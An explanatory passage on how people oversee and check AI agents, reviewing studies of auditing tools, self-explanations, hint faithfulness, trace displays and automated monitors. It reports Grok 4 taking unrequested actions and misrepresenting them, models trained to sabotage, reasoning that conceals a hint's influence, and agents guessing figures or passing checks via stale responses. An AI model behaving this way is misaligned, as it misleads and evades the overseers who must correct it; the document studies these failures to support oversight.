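Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and compared versions of several models. Each model went through 181 scenarios with two auditors, and three judges graded every transcript, which gave each model 1,086 scores per quality. Newer models generally behaved better than their predecessors. Grok 4 repeatedly took steps nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned, which the transcripts showed but the averages didn't.

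As with updates to the robot, a good average can hide a rare but serious fault. The auditor also adapts to each reply, so its conversations with two versions of the agent soon diverge. To compare the versions as the disagreement method does, the supervisor should have both continue the same fixed transcript many times and read the cases where they differ.

A low score can also mean that the model did not notice an opportunity to misbehave. When Anthropic placed temptations later in the scenarios and surrounded them with mundane material, some models overlooked or ignored them. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes predictions from staged situations less reliable. According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri has an add-on that uses the instructions and software from a model's real deployment. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit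 whose documentation for *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in scenarios.

None of Anthropic's announcements reports whether people who have Petri's results predict a model's behavior better than people who don't. The closest thing to such a test with a person concerns finding faults rather than predicting behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models. The person and the agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, and someone who knew there were three would have a one-in-ten chance of guessing which ones they were.

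### Predicting from the agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it acted takes much less computation than resampling it. Suppose the ordering agent says it asked for approval because the order was over €500. The supervisor would expect it to ask about a €600 order too. If the agent places that order without asking, its explanation has misled the supervisor, even if it sounded sensible.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a measure for free-form explanations. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets a reader correctly predict the model's answers to related inputs. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will infer that it would answer "yes" for penguins too. For each explanation, the team collected related questions, discarded those where the explanation implied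 no answer, and calculated

precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer / questions where the explanation implies an answer

When people read the explanations, precision on yes/no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.01). Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not help people predict what the models will do.

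Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, since the reader might have guessed the answers anyway. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the second question. People were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% of the time with it. That is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 with the explanation.

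The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is the most important result here for an overseer. Hong and Roth describe one participant who read that a mail carrier's job is less dangerous than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would rate police work as dangerous. The explanation was persuasive but didn't establish how GPT-4 would rate police work. People did better when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new case.

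Most other evidence comes from studies that use models in place of human readers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease, and five other models predicted its judgment of a similar patient. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used questions about short passages to compare reasoning that a model wrote before answering with justifications it wrote afterwards.

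| Study | Readers | Models explained | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, yes/no questions | 28 people | GPT-4 | 2 points |
| The same | a stronger model | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 | 15 to 16 points |
| The same | a weaker model | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 | 30 to 32 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | five models | 18 models | 4 to 11 points |
| Hong and Roth, reasoning before the answer | a model | three small open models | 18 to 24 points |
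| The same, justification afterwards | a model | three small open models | 3 to 4 points |

The gains for model readers are weak evidence of gains for people. In the study that tested both, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. Some of the model's improvement may also be artificial. Model readers could decline to guess, and declining seems to have counted as an error, so an explanation could raise their scores just by prompting them to answer. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on a narrower task, in which readers judged only what an explanation logically implied.

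Mayne and colleagues also report how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it reduces the reader's errors by 30%. Across the 18 models, explanations reduced errors by between 11% and 37%. By the same formula, the 28 people's errors fell by about 5%, although the tasks and models were different.

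Much of the benefit of an explanation comes from learning about the task rather than the particular model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the share of errors fixed fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The drop occurred in all five model families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in their study of passages, where Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by about 18. For example, reasoning that notes that the passage never mentions a certain office will help a reader predict any competent model's answer.

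All these tests used single questions, while an agent's run may involve dozens of actions. Nobody can predict the exact wording of an agent's email to a supplier. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the measure to free text by measuring whether an explanation narrows the possible outputs, for example to summaries that mention the key event. For the ordering agent, a good test question would be whether it will ask for approval, not how it will phrase the request.

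### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation can help with most predictions and still leave out what decided a particular case. Researchers check for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

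Later tests on open models gave higher figures, but the figures depend heavily on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time according to one automatic grader and 82.6% according to another. The two graders differed by 43 percentage points on hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. Models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules, which is a concern if an agent's users tend to tell it what they hope to hear.

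Which text the overseer reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a count across 12 open models in which words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Counting keywords is a crude measure, since a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it. Even so, an overseer who sees only the agent's final answer will miss much of what its reasoning contains.

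Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are becoming less informative because capable models are misled by hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Their method still finds failures in newer models. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models, and up to 15% for the smallest, all five readers predicted the model's behavior wrongly after reading its explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

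Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas of this kind, where they fixed 6% of the readers' errors, compared with 43% for diabetes cases. But Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, changes in education and occupation misled readers more often than changes in race or sex did.

A hidden influence on a model's reasoning may not show up in any single sentence, so a reader could check each one and find nothing obviously wrong. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that didn't mention the hint. They gave the same model longer and longer portions of it, without the hint. Across 40 problems, the model became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer as it received more of the text. The hint had biased many small choices, such as whether to stop and reconsider.

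*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and different explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. If the ordering agent says it chose a supplier for its fast delivery, but the context includes a flattering email from that supplier, the best check is to rerun the choice, say 20 times with the email and 20 times without. If the agent picks that supplier much less often without the email, the email influenced the choice, even if the agent's explanation doesn't mention it.

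### Explaining a habit

A supervisor may want to know why the agent so often skips approval, more than why it placed one particular order. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* that existing methods explain single actions, single runs or whole policies, but not recurring patterns like this one. Their example is a music service that answers 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown". Playing the song once needs no explanation, and an explanation of the whole policy would mostly cover the other 90% of requests.

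BXRL stands for behavior-explainable reinforcement learning. It defines a behavior as any function m that turns a policy π into a number, with higher numbers meaning more of the behavior. For the warehouse robot, someone could choose a fixed set of crossings with a worker nearby and define

m(π) = average of π(go straight | crossing) over the chosen crossings

The sound robot scores 0 and the faulty copy scores 1. A version that drives on one time in ten scores 0.1. For the ordering agent, m could be the average probability that it orders without asking, over 50 contexts in which the order exceeds the limit. A measure can also be a difference, such as that probability when the supplier offers a discount minus the probability when it doesn't.

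The question "why does it do this?" then becomes "why is m high?". Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could answer it:

- **Training data.** One method estimates which training experiences pushed the policy towards an action or a higher return. It could instead estimate which ones raised m.
- **Inputs.** Shapley values could divide m among the inputs, for example to show how much the worker's distance contributes.
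- **Smallest change.** Another method searches for the policy closest to the present one that reaches a target return. With m as the target, it could show what would have to change for the robot to stop driving at workers.

The measure uses only the probabilities of actions, not their consequences. It is quick to calculate because nobody has to run the agent to the end, and it counts a dangerous habit even when no accident follows. A supervisor could also compute it for an old and a new version of the agent on the same 50 contexts. For the many commercial models that don't output their probabilities, the supervisor would have to estimate them by sampling.

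Choosing which situations and actions to measure is hard. Rachum and colleagues point out that one car may overtake from 20 meters behind and another from 10, so a measure based on the first distance could miss the second car's tendency to overtake. Their example for language models defines sycophancy as the probability of writing "You're right to push back", but a model could flatter the user in other words. A rubric would catch more phrasings, but applying it would again depend on a second model's judgment.

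So far BXRL is a way to formulate the problem. Rachum and colleagues built a driving simulator and defined a collision measure from six hand-picked situations, but did not implement any of the three adapted methods. They call it an open question whether explaining behaviors helps people understand an agent or make better decisions about it.

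## Checking what a language-model agent has done

Most people who use the ordering agent won't study its habits first. They will give it a task, do something else, and come back to a finished result that they must accept or reject. To help them check it, the software keeps a trace. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser, the trace contains

- a plan, which the user can edit before the agent starts;
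- an action log, with a line for each step and the agent's reason for it;
- short summaries of groups of actions;
- screenshots from regular intervals, with links from the log;
- a final summary with the answer.

A screenshot is direct evidence of what was on a page, but the log and summaries are the agent's own account, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Even the final answer may not come from the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of them, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

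### What people missed in the full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results below reflect the combined work of the person and the agent.

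| Task | Wrong results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | the log listed three added items, but the cart had gained two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | the agent guessed a ticket price |

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The final summary gives a single figure for the saving, which looks the same whether the prices behind it are real or guessed.

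Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result, and some opened the details only if something seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand:

- **Flowchart:** the main actions as boxes, with arrows between them.
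- **Citation:** a short text that justifies the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a list of requirements, with a tick for each one the agent met, and a list of the assumptions it made.

A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right, and the reviewer can derive it from the task alone. If the user wants a train fare for a Friday, the agent must search Friday fares. An assumption is a choice the agent made because the task left it open, such as deciding that a museum membership needn't include guests.

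Participants judged three finished tasks with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so the Specification tasks may have contained more obvious errors. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. This applied to both of the wrong answers in the Citation condition but to only one in each of the others, which made it easier to score well with the Citation display. People with the Specification display spent a third longer on each task and consulted the full trace more often, so some of its advantage may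 have come from extra effort.

An agent saves little time if checking its work takes as long as doing the task by hand. Participants expected that one of these tasks would take seven to eight minutes to do themselves, about as long as the reviews took, although thinking aloud slowed the reviews down.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". That may well have been true, since opening a museum's website, finding the ticket prices and multiplying by the number of visits is the right plan even if the agent then reads the wrong price. A good run and a bad one look the same at a flowchart's level of detail, much as the sound robot and its faulty copy do in the open aisle.

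Visible evidence had a similar effect. Another participant accepted a wrong answer because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Such a display justifies trusting the answer only if the reviewer has thought of every criterion and the evidence supports each one.

An outline of the agent's process is still useful because it can reveal a missing step. In one task, the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. An outline is much less useful for finding a step that the agent carried out badly. People also felt lost when a display separated the requirements from the order of events.

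The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Half of the 12 participants cited a reasonable process when they accepted a wrong answer, but participants also cited it when they accepted a right one. They might have missed the same errors without seeing the process. The ranking of the displays fits the explanation, but the unmatched tasks and small numbers could have produced that ranking by chance. A proper test would show two groups the same wrong answers and give only one group an outline of the process.

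### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The third study was better balanced. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The new interface added requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Participants could also use the web and had about five minutes per task.

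| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, a hit rate of 54%. They rejected two of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, so the false-alarm rate fell from 8% to zero.

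The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

This finding comes from only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, but the study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the differences between displays.

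The green ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace indicated that the agent had met it, so they could tick one that the agent wrongly believed it had met. Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, a new display for agents' traces, by asking eight people to find facts in the traces, such as how long a step took. People took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing interface. A good display can make a trace easier to search, but nobody in this study had to judge whether the agent's result was right. Another new display, *PaperTrail* (2026), links each claim in a language model's answer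 about research papers to its evidence. It made people trust the model less, but they do not seem to have edited its text more heavily as a result.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some overseers watch the agent as it works. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites that each contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data or a shopping cart that gains an extra item. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recordings of it. The study counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

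On average, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The paper's table shows an improvement in ten of the 16 tasks, no change in four that everyone already passed, and a decline in two, although the paper reports an improvement in 14. Each of these rates comes from only about 11 people.

The agent probably deserves much of the credit. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five depended most on the person's judgment:

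| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |

People did better at four of the five, but still fell for nearly half of these manipulations on average. They often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not reading the terms and conditions to the end. Because every website contained a manipulation and people lost nothing by stopping, the study can't show how often such cautious overseers would stop a run that was going well.

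Overseeing also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one "did not even see other ones". Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website. One participant suggested that the agent present its top three options and let the user choose, which would at least show the overseer the alternatives.

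### Monitors that pick out decisions

Nobody can read every line of an agent run that lasts for hours, so researchers are building automated monitors that select what a person should see. Researchers have tested these monitors on labeled examples, but those tests don't show whether people make better decisions with a monitor's help.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench, a set of tests for monitors of programming agents. It has three parts, each with 100 cases:

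- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a task description. The monitor must find the behavior in the code that the description no longer covers, such as how to score an unanswered question.
- **SilentSwap** changes what the code does in ways that the existing tests don't catch. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept similar answers.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real programming sessions and cuts them off just before the user objected to something. The monitor must find the decision that caused the objection, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

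The team also built a method that organizes the record before a language model reads it. Fixed rules split the record into pieces, each with its source, and group them by activity. In a recorded session, each group links the user's request, the agent's actions and the results. The language model then lists the decisions a person should check and the evidence for each.

On FeedbackTrace, eight language models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the raw record, and in 37% to 61% when they read the organized version. Every model improved. With the raw record, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Organizing the record raised their average in the longest third to 53%.

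An overseer therefore can't treat an empty list of warnings as proof that a run went well. FeedbackTrace also covers only decisions that a user objected to, so it can't measure help with the decisions users don't notice, which is where an overseer needs it most.

Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in five research tasks. The monitor looked for important choices that the instructions left open, changes to the plan, and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. In one case, a connection test had passed only because it reused an old response. In another, a score had improved because test material had leaked into the training data. Codex disclosed the key issue in all five tasks with the monitor and in none without it. The team chose these tasks as illustrations, so they don't show how often the monitor would help.

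### Finding where the error began

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, and the annotations placed the typical error about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This is a strong reason to check the evidence instead of reading the summary. However, the sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often sound runs contain similar contradictions, and no human has yet checked the annotations.

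In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs by agents that search the web and write up an answer. They divided each run into segments with a single purpose, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Language models suggested which segments contained harmful errors, and human experts reviewed the suggestions. A failed search or an abandoned guess didn't count as a harmful error. Of the runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% still contained a harmful error, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent will handle a similar task properly.

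Their auditing method, DRIFT, follows the agent's claims through the run:

1. List each claim that matters to the answer, where the agent introduced it and where it used it later.
2. Look for support in the trace and rate it as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. Mark a segment as an error if the agent relied there on a claim without proper support.

An agent that mentions a possible supplier in a search hasn't committed to anything. But if it later orders from that supplier and gives the reason as "the supplier has the lowest price", someone should check whether it compared prices.

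The team tested DRIFT with four language models on 1,000 of the runs. F1, which is high only if a monitor finds most of the errors and most of its warnings are right, was 22% to 34% when the models simply read the run and 48% to 55% with DRIFT. However, the models correctly identified the first error in only 20% to 24% of runs, and in 7% to 12% of the harder ones. Newer models may do better. For now, a reviewer can use the marked segments to choose what to read, but should also look at what came before the first one.

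### When to step in

An overseer who watches a run live must also decide when to interrupt. Many errors don't require an interruption because the agent corrects them itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) compiled ReInBench, a collection of 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs, in *When to Intervene?*. The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help. They recovered from 55% of the errors in simulated desktop tasks and 33% of those in web tasks. Recovery usually took two or three steps, though the longest took 78.

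These figures suggest that an overseer who sees an error should wait briefly and then check again. When an error occurred on the desktop tasks, the agent had a 55% chance of eventually correcting it. At least half of the recoveries came within two steps, so an error that remains after two steps has at most about a 38% chance of correction. Seeing the agent fix one mistake is little reason to relax. Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they corrected every error, but only 18% of those in which they corrected some, no better than the 21% for runs in which they corrected none. The runs with full recovery may have been easier, so these figures don't prove that recovery caused the success.

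The team trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that persisted, depending on the agent, and around 70% of its warnings were right. The team didn't try intervening, so the study can't show whether interrupting the agent at those moments would have helped.

How long the overseer should wait before stepping in also depends on what the agent might do next. The overseer can leave a wrong figure in a draft spreadsheet for a few steps. If the ordering agent is about to send a payment or delete a file, the overseer should stop it first, because a later correction may not undo the harm.

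### One review from start to finish

This invented example resembles the aquarium and museum tasks in the studies. A family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, wants to visit a museum four times in a year. The agent recommends an annual pass and reports that it would save them €66. It counted €20 for each adult, €14 for the older child and nothing for the younger one, so four visits would cost €216. The pass costs €150. The plan is sensible and the arithmetic is correct.

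**1. The reviewer lists the requirements** from the question before reading the agent's explanation, because a list the agent wrote may leave out whatever the agent overlooked. Here, the pass must admit the whole family and cover all four visits, and the prices must be current. Nothing in the log indicates that the agent checked whom the pass admits. According to the museum's website, the €150 pass covers only one adult, and a pass for two adults costs €180.

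**2. Listing the assumptions.** The agent used the standard adult price, which is correct only if the family lives outside the city. They live in the city, so each adult pays €18.

**3. The reviewer checks the evidence for each item.** For every price, the reviewer opens the screenshot and reads the text around the number. Here, that text shows that the €14 ticket is for children aged 6 to 17, and a 5-year-old pays €10.

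**4. The overseer looks for what the agent did not find.** The log shows that the agent's search for a joining fee ended on a page that failed to load. The agent continued as if there were no fee, but the museum charges new members €10.

**5. Decide.** The table shows how each correction changes the answer.

| Step | Error it catches | Day tickets | Pass | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer | – | €216 | €150 | €66 |
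| Requirements | a condition the agent never checked | €216 | €180 | €36 |
| Assumptions | a choice that doesn't fit the user | €200 | €180 | €20 |
| Evidence | a misread source | €184 | €180 | €4 |
| Missing information | a gap the agent treated as zero | €184 | €190 | −€6 |

The pass would cost the family €6 more than day tickets, so the reviewer rejects the recommendation. Correcting any one of the four errors alone would still have shown a saving, and a reviewer who stopped after finding the first three would have bought the pass.

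A reviewer can still miss something that neither they nor the agent considered, such as free entry on the first Sunday of the month. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study similarly said that users could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. Reviewers can partly guard against this by doing a short search of their own, without following the agent's links.

If the reviewer sends the task back, the instructions should include the corrected facts. In the 95 failed runs, agents often responded to a problem by changing their next action while keeping the mistaken belief behind it, and no response fully repaired the damage. An agent told only to "try again" might therefore arrive at the same €66 through different steps. A better instruction would specify the two-adult pass, the residents' price, the child's age group and the joining fee.

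Five steps are a lot of work for a €6 difference, and a family might reasonably skip most of them. For an order of several thousand euros, the supervisor should complete all five before the agent pays.
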